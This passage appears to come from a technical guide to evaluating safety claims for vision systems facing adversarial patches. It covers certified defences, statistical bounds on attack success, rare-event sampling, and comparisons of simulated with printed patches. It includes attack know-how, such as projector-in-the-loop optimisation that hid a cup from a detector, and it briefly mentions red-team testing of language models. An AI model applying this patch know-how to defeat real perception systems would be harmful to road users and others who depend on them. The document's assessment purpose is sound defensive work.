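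Other recent work aims to reduce the computation or extend the guarantee. The 36 single masks alone require 1,080 classifications per second for a camera that records 30 frames per second. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses only one round of masks, arranged so that each possible patch position is covered by at least $k$ masks. Lyu, Lin and colleagues report certified accuracy up to 13.4% higher than PatchCleanser's on standard image datasets. When the labels disagree, the method outputs a label that appears exactly $k$ times. An assessor should check how the proof handles an attacker who makes a wrong label also appear $k$ times.

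Some certificates guarantee only that the system will detect an attack. This is an easier goal than classifying the image correctly, because the system only has to raise an alarm. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports that its method certifies almost every image that the model classifies correctly. However, Xiang and colleagues note that an attacker could trigger the alarm constantly. They also found that three earlier papers had not counted false alarms on clean images as errors, which made the defences look better than they were.

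### What a patch certificate assumes

Certified accuracy is measured on clean test images with known labels. A vehicle that encounters a patched sign has neither the clean image nor the label. *MRCert* (2026) therefore separately measures how often a defence can both recover the correct label from an image that already contains a patch and prove that the result is robust. A safety case can use ordinary certified accuracy as a statistical estimate for similar signs, but not as a guarantee for each sign on the road.

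The proof also requires every pixel outside the patch to stay the same. A real patch can break this condition if it casts a shadow, changes the camera's automatic exposure or spreads into neighbouring pixels through blur and image compression. The developer can allow for blur by certifying a slightly larger patch, but that doesn't help with a change in exposure, which affects the whole image. Most certificates also assume a single patch, but an attacker could put up two.

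Patch size causes the most trouble for a moving camera, because a patch spans more pixels as the camera approaches it. Certificates commonly cover patches of up to about 2% of the image, which is a square of 32 by 32 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels in the image that the model receives, a 25 cm patch seen straight on is 32 pixels wide at about 7.8 metres, so the certificate holds only beyond that distance. This may be enough for a car at 30 mph that has to recognise a sign from 26 metres away, where the patch spans less than 10 pixels. The certificate is useless for a robot arm whose camera is half a metre from the patch, which would span 500 pixels.

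The calculation is different for a model that receives a close-up of the sign, resized to a fixed width. Saxena and colleagues' 20-pixel patch is 16% of the image's width. If a 75 cm sign fills the image, the certificate covers patches up to about 12 cm wide at every distance. The 30 cm patches in the stop-sign claim would span 51 pixels, so the certificate would never apply to them. It would also not cover a patch that stops an earlier part of the system from finding the sign.

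Certificates for more complex outputs are less developed. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends them to classifiers that list several objects in an image, and guarantees minimum precision (the share of listed objects that are really there) and recall (the share of real objects that the model lists). For object detectors, a 2022 defence called ObjectSeeker can certify that a patch will not hide a particular object, without needing the patch's size in advance. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), ObjectSeeker certified 10 to 40 percentage points more than earlier methods and reduced performance on clean images by only 1%. Its guarantee covers only hidden objects, so a safety case needs a separate argument for patches that make a detector read "stop" as "speed limit".

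In 2023, Xiang and colleagues listed certifying complete driving systems as an open problem, because existing certificates covered only parts of perception. PatchCleanser's method is also difficult to apply to robot policies, because it checks whether labels match under different masks. A robot policy can output continuous movements that differ slightly under every mask, so the developer would first have to define how far a movement can deviate and still be safe.

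### Certificates over random conditions

CC-Cert offers a different kind of guarantee. It estimates how often random changes to an image, such as rotation or brightness, would change the model's label. Let $g$ be half the gap between the two highest class probabilities. If they are 0.90 and 0.06, $g$ is 0.42. Let $Z$ be the largest change in any class probability after a random transformation. The label cannot change while $Z$ is below $g$, and for any positive number $\tau$,

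$$P(\text{label changes}) \;\le\; P(Z \ge g) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\tau Z}\big]}{e^{\tau g}}$$

The true average in the numerator is unknown, so Pautov and colleagues estimate it from $n = 200$ random transformations and choose the $\tau$ that gives the smallest bound. They repeat this $k = 30$ times, keep the largest of the 30 results, and divide it by $\delta = 0.9$ as a safety margin. An image counts as certified if the final value is below a chosen threshold, such as one in 10,000.

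Because the method uses the size of each change, it can produce tiny probabilities from only 6,000 transformations. Counting failures would support a bound of only about 0.05% at 95% confidence after 6,000 transformations without a failure. The extra precision depends on an assumption about rare cases. If $C$ is the standard deviation of $e^{\tau Z}$ divided by its mean, the chance that the calculated bound is too low is less than

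$$\left(\frac{1}{1 + n(1-\delta)^2 / C^2}\right)^{k}$$

This chance is negligible if $C$ is about 1, as Pautov and colleagues assume. But $C$ can be about 1,000 if one rotation in a million changes the class probabilities drastically and all the others barely affect them. The expression is then 0.9999, which guarantees almost nothing. The 6,000 transformations would almost certainly not include the harmful rotation, so the problem would not show up in the data.

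Their results may show this problem. On 500 small photographs, under combined random changes in scale and brightness, they certified 10.4% of the images at a failure probability below one in 10 billion. Only 10.2% were classified correctly at every setting in a grid they tested. If both figures refer to the same 500 images, at least one certified image failed at a tested setting.

Combining transformations also reduced certified accuracy. The normally trained model classified 91.2% of unchanged images correctly. With a threshold of one in 10,000, its certified accuracy was 71.0% for rotations up to 10 degrees, 55.2% for brightness changes up to 40%, and 21.8% for both together. Its certified accuracy for contrast and brightness changes together was zero.

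These certificates are based on conditions drawn at random from ranges that the tester selects, and they do not model an attacker. Pautov and colleagues say they did not consider the worst case. A developer could paste a patch into the image first and then apply the random transformations. If the assumption about rare cases held, the result would bound how often that patch succeeds on that image, but it would not cover other patches or an attacker who chooses the conditions.

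## Estimating the success rate and its uncertainty

Once the search for attacks ends, the developer needs to know how often each finished patch works. CC-Cert can estimate very small probabilities from a few thousand samples, but only if cases too rare to appear in the sample are not extreme enough to distort the estimate. Counting successes takes many more trials but assumes only that the trials are independent and that test conditions occur as often as they would in deployment.

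### The basic count

The procedure for one patch is:

1. Fix the patch design, the software release and the definition of a failure.
2. Decide how many trials to run.
3. Draw fresh conditions from the deployment distribution, leaving out any that helped to optimise or choose the patch.
4. Run each trial with and without the patch, and keep those in which the system succeeds without it.
5. Count the kept trials, $n$, and the attack successes among them, $k$.
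6. Compute an upper bound on the true success rate.

The standard choice for the last step is the Clopper-Pearson bound. The 95% upper bound $U$ is the solution of

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, U^i (1-U)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

The left side is the chance of seeing $k$ successes or fewer if the true rate is $U$. A rate above $U$ would make such a low count even less likely. With no successes, only the first term remains, and the solution is

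$$U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The table shows how many trials it takes to reach a given bound.

| 95% upper bound | No successes | One success | Two successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the same figures of 299, 2,995 and 29,956 for tests that try to provoke harmful output from AI models. Making the bound ten times smaller takes about ten times as many trials. *PRoA* (Zhang, 2022) also aims to bound a failure rate with stated confidence, without assumptions about the network.

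A patch that succeeds in 75 of 5,000 approaches has an observed success rate of 1.5% and an upper bound of 1.8%, which is below the stop-sign claim's 2% limit. With 3 successes in 200 approaches, the observed rate is the same but the upper bound is 3.8%.

Deciding the number of trials in advance matters because a developer could otherwise restart the test every time the attack succeeds. Suppose a patch succeeds 2% of the time. The probability of 149 trials without a success is then about 5%, but a developer who makes 14 attempts at such a run has a better than even chance of completing at least one. An assessor should therefore ask for the logs of abandoned tests.

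The developer must also define what counts as a trial. The stop-sign claim counts approaches, so the 100 or more frames in one approach are one trial. Kaur's example of the confusion caused by an unclear definition is Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 language model, which counted 4 harmful cases among 328 prompts, although the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. Readers can calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

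### Zero successes in 21 pairs of photographs

Shrestha and colleagues photographed printed roof decals on two die-cast model vehicles. They took 24 pairs of pictures, each pair showing a vehicle with and without the decal from the same position. In 21 pairs, the simulated full-scale altitude was within the range they had tested in simulation, and the detector found the vehicle in all 21 pictures with the decal. The one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of missed detections is therefore $1 - 0.05^{1/21} = 0.133$.

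This upper bound is too high to exclude the simulated rate of 0.121. If the printed decal succeeded at that rate, 21 independent pairs would produce no successes 6.7% of the time, just above the 5% cut-off. The detector tested on the photographs was RetinaNet, which the decal had defeated in only 5.1% of simulated cases across all viewpoints. At that rate, a third of such tests would produce no successes.

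The other three pairs showed one of the vehicles from the closest distance, equivalent to an altitude below the simulated range of 19 to 63 metres. In two of these pairs, the detector detected the vehicle when it had no decal. The decal succeeded in one of those two, the only success of the session, where it lowered the detector's score from 0.570 to 0.356.

Shrestha and colleagues left these pairs out because of their altitude, not their result. This is reasonable for a bound that covers 19 to 63 metres, but readers can judge it only because the three pairs were reported. Including the two usable pairs would give 1 success in 23 and a bound of 19.0%. In near-overhead simulations, the success rate rose from 3.6% above 50 metres to 69.1% below 30 metres, so a safety case that used the 13.3% bound would have to exclude drones flying lower than 19 metres.

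The exclusion also shows how much losing pairs can affect a small test. If all 24 pairs had been usable and none had succeeded, the bound would have been 11.7%, just low enough to rule out the simulated rate. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that distinguishing a rate of 12.1% from zero requires about 100 usable pairs. With no successes, 100 independent pairs would give a bound of 3.0%.

A test in which no attack succeeds is more convincing if the developer can show that it would have detected an attack that worked. Kaur recommends measuring this with a positive control, a reference system known to have the weakness. For adversarial patches, the developer could run the same test on an older model that a known patch defeats. If the known patch fails too, the test setup may be at fault.

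### Why 1,000 frames may be worth 39

The Clopper-Pearson bound treats every trial as independent. Frames from the same scene share the sign, the background and usually the light, so once a patch has failed in one frame it will probably fail in the next. For scenes with $m$ frames each and a within-scene correlation of $\rho$, the usual correction divides the number of frames by the design effect:

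$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 1,000 frames from 20 scenes, $m$ is 50. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the design effect is 25.5 and the frames are equivalent to about 39 independent frames. Zero successes in 39 independent trials gives an upper bound of about 7% on the success rate, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 independent trials.

Kaur warns that putting $n_{\text{eff}}$ into the Clopper-Pearson formula is only a rough approximation, and recommends a beta-binomial model. This model gives each scene its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and computes the chance of seeing no successes in any scene. The developer can also avoid assuming a correlation by counting each scene as one trial, which succeeds if the patch works in any of its frames. The four methods give very different bounds for the same 1,000 frames without a success:

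| Treatment of the frames | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 1,000 independent trials | 0.3% |
| Beta-binomial model, $\rho = 0.5$ | 3.3% |
| 39 effective trials, $\rho = 0.5$ | 7.4% |
| 20 trials, one per scene | 13.9% |

The last bound holds for any correlation between frames within a scene, as long as the scenes are independent. If a patch's average success rate is $p$, the chance that it never works in a randomly chosen scene is at most $1-p$, however correlated the frames are. The chance of no successes in 20 scenes is therefore at most $(1-p)^{20}$.

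A test without any successes gives no information about $\rho$, because analysts estimate this correlation from how successes cluster. Suppose one patch works in a random 0.2% of frames, and another works in every frame of 5% of scenes. The first has a 14% chance of producing no successes in the 1,000 frames, and the second has a 36% chance. The test results would then be identical, although the second patch's average success rate is 25 times higher.

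The developer therefore has to estimate $\rho$ another way. They can run a stronger or larger patch through the same scenes and measure how its successes cluster, or use the correlation between the model's confidence scores, which vary even when no attack succeeds. Either estimate may differ from the correlation for the patch under test, so a cautious developer would also report the one-trial-per-scene bound. Under Kaur's reporting template, developers give the correlation "estimated from the run, or an upper bound", but after a test with no successes they can give only an upper bound.

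More frames from the same scenes add little information. With $\rho = 0.5$, even a million frames from 20 scenes are equivalent to at most 40 independent frames. New scenes are usually more expensive than extra frames, which may explain why published tests often have so few. Schack and colleagues repeated some of their tests with a second camera, but always in the same indoor scene, so their data can't show how much the results vary between scenes.

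Clustering also weakens the decal study's physical result. The 21 pairs came from seven positions, and Shrestha and colleagues treated each position as one independent observation when analysing the confidence scores. Counting seven trials instead of 21 raises the upper bound from 13.3% to 34.8%. This bound would still apply only to vehicles like the two models, because two vehicles are too few to support a bound for vehicles in general.

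### A bootstrap over three vehicles

The simulated part of the study is larger, with 2,534 test cases, but these show only three vehicles: a box truck (1,199 cases) and two pickups (698 and 637). Shrestha and colleagues allowed for this with a cluster bootstrap. A program draws three vehicles at random from the three, allowing repeats, and recalculates the success rate from all the cases for the vehicles drawn. It does this thousands of times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

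With only three vehicles, this range runs from the lowest vehicle success rate to the highest. The program draws the vehicle with the lowest rate all three times with probability $(1/3)^3$, or 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% that the method cuts off at the bottom. The same applies to the vehicle with the highest rate at the top. If the three rates were 2%, 10% and 30%, the range would be 2% to 30%, however many pictures of each vehicle there were.

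Shrestha and colleagues call these intervals conservative because they can exclude zero only if the effect appears on all three vehicles. For a claim about other vehicles, the intervals are more likely to be too narrow. If the three were a random sample of vehicles, all of them would be above the median rate one time in eight and all below it one time in eight, so the interval would miss the median a quarter of the time, despite its nominal 95% confidence. Rendering more vehicles would address this, as Shrestha and colleagues also recommend.

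### Separating the pattern from the paper

To measure net attack success, a tester repeats each trial with the control patch in the same position. These are the simulated results for the roof decal with the printer's colours, from one optimisation run:

| Model | Decal | Control | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 5.1% | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 2.9% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| FCOS | 5.3% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
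| YOLOv8n | 4.1% | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| SegFormer-B0 | 12.7% | 0.1% | 12.7% |
| CLIPSeg, "a car" | 43.3% | 32.6% | 10.6% |

(Rounding explains the small mismatches.)

The first four models are detectors. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that between half and nine tenths of the decals' raw success against detectors came from simply having an object on the roof. In their figures, the share is about nine tenths for FCOS and YOLOv8n, but Faster R-CNN falls below the stated range, at a little over a third. Without the control, a reader would think that the optimised pattern had defeated FCOS in 5.3% of cases.

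The choice of control can change the estimated success rate as much as including a control does. The control in the table was the ordinary cargo marking from which the optimisation started. On SegFormer-B0, Shrestha and colleagues also tried a plain grey square of the same size, which succeeded in 8.2% of cases, compared with 0.1% for the cargo marking. Measured against the grey square, the decal's net success is 4.5%. A control can also improve the model's output. The segmentation model often missed parts of the box truck's plain roof, and adding the unoptimised decal improved its outline of the truck in 98% of cases. Developers should therefore test several controls, including a blank one, and report each result.

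Physical tests often omit the control. Yan and colleagues compared people wearing a 24 cm printed patch with people wearing none, so their success rates include any effect of covering part of the body with paper. They also gave no confidence intervals. They ran only 20 trials per combination of distance and angle, so 16 successes would be compatible with any true rate from 56% to 94%.

The net success rate needs its own uncertainty estimate. Suppose a vehicle misses 26 of 500 signs with the patch and 18 of the same 500 with the control, a net rate of 1.6%. The uncertainty depends on how many signs it missed in only one of the two tests. If it missed 14 only with the patch and 6 only with the control, chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to the patch 5.8% of the time, so the data would be too weak to show that the pattern made a difference.

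The right figure for a safety case depends on what the case has to show. To calculate the harm from attacks, the developer should count every failure with the patch in place, as the stop-sign claim does. Subtracting the control's failure rate would remove real accidents from the total. The safety case may already include signs obscured by dirt or snow, but those figures don't cover the additional signs that attackers obscure.

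Net success is the better measure for finding the cause of failures and choosing a remedy. If most of the failures also occur with the control, a filter for adversarial patterns will achieve little, and the developer should train the model on partly covered signs. Net success is also needed for testing a defence because, as Shrestha and colleagues point out, the defence could otherwise get credit for suppressing an effect that came partly from the presence of an object.

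### Testing many patches

A 95% bound fails for up to one patch in 20, so a developer who tests 20 patches should expect that one of the bounds may be too low. To get 95% confidence for all of them together, the developer can divide the permitted error of 0.05 by the number of patches, a method called the Bonferroni correction. For $J$ patches without any successes, each tested in $n$ trials, the bound becomes

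$$U = 1 - \left(\frac{0.05}{J}\right)^{1/n}$$

With 20 patches and 299 trials each, the bound is 1.98% instead of 1.00%. The correction roughly doubles the bound, or doubles the number of trials needed to keep it at 1.00%. It remains valid if the patches resemble each other or if the developer tests them all under the same simulated conditions.

The stop-sign claim covers 40 patches with 95% confidence for all of them together. Dividing 5,000 simulated approaches equally among the patches gives each one 125. If no attack succeeds, the upper bound on each patch's success rate is 5.2%, above the 2% limit. Reaching 2% takes 331 approaches per patch without a success. In simulation, the developer can render all 5,000 approaches with every patch. The 200 real approaches can't be reused this way, and five per patch would give a bound of 74% even with no successes. The real approaches therefore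 can't establish the rate by themselves and are more useful for checking the simulation.

Alternatively, the developer can test all the patches on one sample of conditions, pick the most successful, and estimate its success rate on a new sample. The bound from the new sample needs no correction for testing several patches, but it applies only to the selected patch, and the first sample may have missed a stronger one. This method suits a claim about the patch an attacker would choose after similar testing. A claim about every tested patch still needs the correction.

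Using the same trials to choose the most successful patch and to estimate its success rate biases the estimate upward. Suppose 20 patches all have a true success rate of 5%, and a tester runs each of them 100 times. The most successful patch will typically show about 9 successes, which gives an estimate of 9%, nearly double the true rate.

Selecting among software releases is more dangerous for a safety case. If 20 releases all fail in 5% of patched approaches, the best one will typically show a single failure in 100 trials. The ordinary bound for one failure is 4.7%, which is below the true rate, and in 53% of such comparisons at least one release will have one failure or none. A developer who chose a release for its low failure rate should therefore test it again on new conditions before reporting a bound.

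Selection also makes published rates hard to compare. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that conclusions about which AI system is safer, or which attack is stronger, often rest on attack success rates that do not measure the same thing. Its main example is jailbreaking language models, but the problem also applies to patches. For example, comparing the success rate of the best of 20 patches on one vehicle with that of a single patch on another doesn't show which vehicle is more robust.

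These bounds apply only to patches that already exist. To cover new patches, a developer could treat a whole optimisation run, from a new random start to a finished patch, as one trial. Kaur similarly counts a hundred attempts by a human tester as one trial if the tester adapts each attempt to the previous one. If 59 independent runs all produce patches below the 2% limit, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that less than 5% of such runs would exceed it. But even if only 5% of runs exceed the limit, an attacker who runs the optimiser 100 times and keeps the best patch would almost certainly exceed it. The claim also doesn't cover attackers with a better optimiser.

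### Rates too small to count

Plain counting requires many trials when failures are very rare. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. The two main ways to reduce this number both direct the simulation towards failures.

**Importance sampling** draws the dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, then gives each trial a smaller weight to compensate. If conditions $t$ have a real probability $\pi(t)$ and the tester draws them with probability $q(t)$, the estimated success rate of patch $d$ is

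$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(t_i)}{q(t_i)}\, S(d, t_i)$$

with $S$ as before. Suppose the developer suspects that a patch works mainly when the sun is directly behind the sign, which happens in 0.1% of approaches. A plain sample of 5,000 would contain about five of these. The developer instead draws 2,500 approaches with the sun behind the sign and 2,500 others. The first group gets a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$ and the second a weight of $0.999/0.5 = 1.998$. If the patch succeeds 500 times in the first group and never in the second, the estimate is

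$$\hat{p} = \frac{500 \times 0.002 + 0 \times 1.998}{5{,}000} = 0.0002$$

or 0.02%. The usual formula gives a standard error of only 0.0008%, which looks extremely precise.

That precision depends on the patch never working in the other conditions. One success in the second group would have tripled the estimate to 0.06%. The second group contains only 2,500 approaches, so a 95% bound that allows for undetected successes there is about 0.17%. Plain sampling would probably have given a tighter bound. Its expected result is one success in 5,000 approaches, which gives 0.09%.

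Importance sampling gives a tight bound only if the developer has other evidence that failures outside the oversampled conditions are rare. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, propose getting this evidence from abstract interpretation, a mathematical analysis of the network. The analysis computes a region of inputs that contains all the failures and usually some harmless inputs too, and importance sampling then estimates the failure rate within that region. In principle, this would rule out failures outside the region, but it is hard to imagine such an analysis covering both a large vision model and the renderer that produces its inputs.

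**Multilevel splitting** breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps. Suppose a car at 30 mph fails to stop if it recognises the sign at a distance $r$ of less than 26 metres. The program:

1. simulates 1,000 approaches from the deployment distribution and keeps the 100 in which the car recognised the sign latest, say at $r < 45$ metres
2. copies these until it again has 1,000
3. makes many small random changes to the conditions of each copy, in a way that preserves their natural frequencies and keeps $r$ below 45 metres
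4. keeps the latest 100 of the new set, and repeats until it reaches 26 metres.

If the next two levels are 38 and 32 metres, and 300 of the last 1,000 approaches fall below 26 metres, the estimate is

$$P(r<45)\,P(r<38 \mid r<45)\,P(r<32 \mid r<38)\,P(r<26 \mid r<32) = 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.0003$$

or 0.03%.

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that the network could violate 172 of 500 properties. Splitting found a violation of all 172, typically in about three seconds per property. Plain sampling with 10 billion samples took about three minutes and missed eight of the rarest violations.

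Splitting is much less attractive when each trial requires a rendered scene, because each small random change in step 3 needs a new simulation. For their largest image classifier, Webb and colleagues used 300 samples and made up to 2,000 changes to each, which is up to 600,000 runs per level. Plain counting could estimate a rate of 0.03% to within about 10% from about 330,000 approaches in total. With settings like these, splitting is worth considering only for much rarer failures.

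Splitting can also miss failures without warning. Suppose a patch works both in glare and in deep shadow, but the first 100 survivors all come from glare. If small changes never turn a bright scene into a dark one, the program will miss the failures in shadow. Webb and colleagues found that making more changes per sample improved the results, and that keeping too large a share of samples at each level biased them. They used the spread of 30 repeated runs to show uncertainty, but runs that all miss the same region can still give similar estimates. The method also needs a score that gets steadily worse as a failure approaches. If a patch works only in a narrow range of distances, the score may not worsen at neighbouring ones.

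A developer can check for some of these problems by comparing the method's estimate with that of plain sampling on a stronger patch, whose success rate plain sampling can measure, and by starting some runs from known failures of different kinds. Webb and colleagues made a similar comparison for their more common violations, and the two methods agreed.

Neither method should treat the patch design as another random condition. Webb and colleagues warn that their approach may be unsuitable against an effective adversary, because the failures may occupy a region so small that random inputs would almost never reach it. Randomly coloured patches are nearly always harmless, so a tiny failure rate over random designs would give no assurance against an optimised patch.

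## Checking the simulation against printed patches

Running more simulated approaches makes an estimate more precise, but it can't correct the error from a renderer that makes patches weaker or stronger than they are in print. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between attack success in simulation and attack success with printed patches under matched conditions. Developers can measure it by photographing a printed patch, rendering the same views and comparing the model's outputs.

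### Running matched trials

The procedure for one patch is:

1. Fix the patch design, the software release, the renderer's settings and the definition of a failure.
2. Draw a sample of conditions from the deployment distribution, and choose some of them at random for physical tests.
3. Print the patch and measure its colours.
4. At each position, photograph the object with no patch, with a control patch and with the adversarial patch.
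5. Record the camera's position and exposure, the light level and the direction of the sun.
6. Render the same views from the recorded values, which may differ from the planned ones.
7. Run the model on both versions and note whether the attack succeeded in each.

For a claim about approaches, the developer matches whole sequences of frames and counts one outcome per approach.

In each pair, the attack succeeds in both versions, only in print, only in simulation, or in neither. If it succeeds only in print in $b$ of the $n$ pairs and only in simulation in $c$, the two success rates differ by $|b-c|/n$, but the versions disagree on $(b+c)/n$ of the pairs. If 20 of 100 pairs succeed only in print and another 20 only in simulation, the success rates are identical even though the simulation is wrong about 40 pairs.

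Comparing the photographs and renderings without a patch provides an early check on the renderer. If the model recognises the sign in the photograph but misses it in the rendering, the renderer is unreliable.

Photographing each view at least twice also helps, because repeat photographs show how much of the disagreement with the simulation comes from noise that even a perfect renderer could not predict. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* reports photographing an unchanging laboratory scene with three cameras at 30-second intervals. On average, 78% of the pixels changed from one photograph to the next. Most of the changes may have been tiny, but a patch that only just works could succeed in one photograph and fail in the next.

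Printing and mounting many patches is slow, and people don't stand still. Bagley and colleagues avoided both problems with their screen and cardboard people, which let them change the patch without changing the position, pose or light. They also showed a black screen and a random pattern as controls. For each patch, they averaged the highest detection score from each frame. However, a screen emits light and involves no printer, so this method can't be used to check whether a renderer handles ink, paper and gloss correctly. It is better for comparing many designs before printing a few of them.

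### Seven scenes, photographed and rebuilt

Yuan and Zhang used matched trials to validate AdvScene, their method for testing patches in scenes rebuilt from photographs. The seven objects were three road signs and four everyday items, such as a laptop and a binder. For each object, they rebuilt the scene from photographs taken without a patch, optimised a patch for a single view, and added it to the rebuilt scene. They then attached a printed copy to the real object and photographed it from many positions. The set contains about 305 images per scene.

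A program estimated the camera's position for each photograph of the printed patch, and AdvScene rendered the scene from that position. The patches were optimised and tested on the same classifier, a vision transformer. The attack counted as successful only if the classifier output the attacker's chosen label.

For comparison, Yuan and Zhang also tested a flat overlay, which transforms the patch to suit the view and pastes it onto a rendering of the clean scene. The table shows success rates and, in brackets, each simulation's error in percentage points.

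| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Rebuilt scene | Flat overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | under 15° | 62.57% | 58.55% (−4.0) | 50.02% (−12.6) |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.22% | 31.71% (+1.5) | 57.66% (+27.4) |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.19% | 0.00% (−0.2) | 59.85% (+59.7) |
| 1 to 3 m | under 15° | 60.71% | 63.74% (+3.0) | 44.47% (−16.2) |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 48.96% | 53.40% (+4.4) | 47.19% (−1.8) |
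| 1 to 3 m | 45° or more | 66.89% | 61.63% (−5.3) | 55.60% (−11.3) |
| 3 m or more | under 15° | 24.70% | 42.17% (+17.5) | 13.89% (−10.8) |
| 3 m or more | 15° to 45° | 20.24% | 34.79% (+14.6) | 8.33% (−11.9) |
| **All** | **all** | **45.26%** | **45.96% (+0.7)** | **51.72% (+6.5)** |

The overlay's error is largest in close views from the side, where the simulated attack succeeded in 59.85% of cases but the printed patch almost never worked. Yuan and Zhang attribute this to the way an overlay can keep a patch looking as if it faced the camera, while a real patch on a surface becomes narrow and distorted. The result may not apply to every overlay, because Yuan and Zhang did not test the method used by Hingun and colleagues, who fitted the warp to the outline of each sign.

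The rebuilt scene did much better at close range, even though the rendered patch used the colours of the digital design rather than those of the print. This is encouraging, but the trials did not vary the lighting, which other researchers have found hard to simulate.

### Testing the 99.30% figure

Yuan and Zhang summarise the comparison with a measure they call consistency:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \left|\text{ASR}_{\text{rendered}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{printed}}\right|$$

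For all the views together, the consistency is 99.30% for the rebuilt scene and 93.54% for the overlay. These figures compare overall averages, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Calculating the consistency separately for each of the eight groups of views and then averaging the results gives 93.7% for the rebuilt scene and 81.0% for the overlay. By this stricter standard, the rebuilt scene is less accurate, but its lead over the overlay is larger.

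The overlay's rate is too low in six of the eight groups, but its overall rate is 6.5 points too high because two very large overestimates at close range outweigh the rest. A developer who looked only at the overall rate might wrongly think the overlay errs on the safe side.

Views from 3 metres or more matter most for vehicles. At these distances, the overlay scores better on consistency than the rebuilt scene because the formula ignores the direction of the error. The rebuilt scene overstates the attack's success by 15 to 17 percentage points, while the overlay understates it by 11 to 12, which is worse for a safety case. At the wider angle, a developer relying on the overlay would report a success rate of 8% for patches that succeeded 20% of the time when printed. The rebuilt scene's estimates aren't always conservative, since they are up to 5 points too low in three of the closer groups.

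Yuan and Zhang suspect that errors in the reconstruction and the estimated camera position matter more at long range, because the object covers fewer pixels. They therefore concentrate on near and medium distances in later experiments. That is sensible for studying how attacks depend on viewpoint, but it leaves out the distances at which a car has to recognise a sign, such as 26 metres at 30 mph.

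High consistency also becomes easier to achieve as successful attacks become rarer. If a printed patch succeeds 2% of the time and never succeeds in simulation, the consistency is 98%. A simulation can reach 100% without using the images. A program that randomly labeled each photograph a success with 45.26% probability would match Yuan and Zhang's printed rate on average, but it would label only about half of the individual photographs correctly. Yuan and Zhang had the matched pairs needed for a stricter test, but their consistency measure uses only the averages.

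Seven objects are also too few to establish a gap of 0.7 points. If the gap's standard deviation across objects were 10 points, seven objects would give its average only to within about 9 points, no matter how many photographs were taken of each.

### Printed patches in other studies

*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, the 2025 study that measured camera noise, also found that patches lowered detectors' confidence much less when printed than when added digitally. The study optimised patches for five objects, including a car and a stop sign, against two object detectors. The patches were printed on an industrial printer that costs about $35,000 and photographed from half a metre away. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with digital patches and 0.90 with printed ones.

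A detector usually reports every object whose confidence is above some threshold, so confidence alone doesn't give an attack's success rate. At a threshold of 0.5, the digital patches would have hidden the object in two of the ten object-detector pairs, and the printed patches in none. At 0.6, the digital patches would have hidden it in three pairs and the printed patches in one.

Such a gap is an unreliable safety margin, because the patches came from a standard software library at its default settings and the same study shows how an attacker could avoid the gap. The researchers projected a pattern onto the object, photographed it, updated the pattern and repeated, so the optimisation included the real light and camera. In one example, a digitally optimised patch reduced a detector's confidence in a cup from 1.0 to 0.4 when added to the image digitally, but had no effect in print. A patch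 optimised with the projector hid the cup from the detector completely. This attack needs a stationary object, a suitable surface and a clear line of sight for the projector. Still, it suggests that much of the gap came from how the printed patches were made, and that physical patterns can be much stronger than those patches.

Schack and colleagues had found a similar problem with coloured light in 2024. Their printed patch stopped working under blue to violet light (hues of 200 to 300 degrees on the colour wheel). When they changed the hue digitally, they saw only slight disturbances, and at different hues. They also compared real and imitated lamplight, and the detector scored 0.40 under the real light and 0.14 under the imitation. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because they trained the network that imitated the lamp on 23 images and tested it on one. A better imitation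 might have narrowed the difference.

Other patches in the same study worked very well in print. Schack and colleagues attached patches about 7 cm wide to individual objects under normal light. The detector's average confidence fell from 0.78 to zero for a cup and from 0.67 to zero for a bottle, but only from 0.81 to 0.51 for a potted plant.

Simulation can also predict which of two designs is stronger even if it gets the rates wrong. Bagley and colleagues developed patches with larger areas of uniform colour, which lose less detail at a distance. In digital tests, a person detector's average precision was 92.2% with random noise, 25.0% with an older patch, and 22.2% and 16.3% with two of the new designs. In the tests with cardboard people, the new designs also lowered detection scores more than the older patch did at most distances and angles.

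Bagley and colleagues also ran physical tests on detectors they had not used to optimise the patches, but wrote that the results "were not good enough to be reported". An assessor would need those results. If researchers publish physical results mainly when attacks work, the sim-to-real gap will look smaller in the literature than it is.

Some claims of successful transfer include no success rate. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that its patches consistently achieve high success rates after printing. The evidence consists of example images, which show that the attack can work but not how often.

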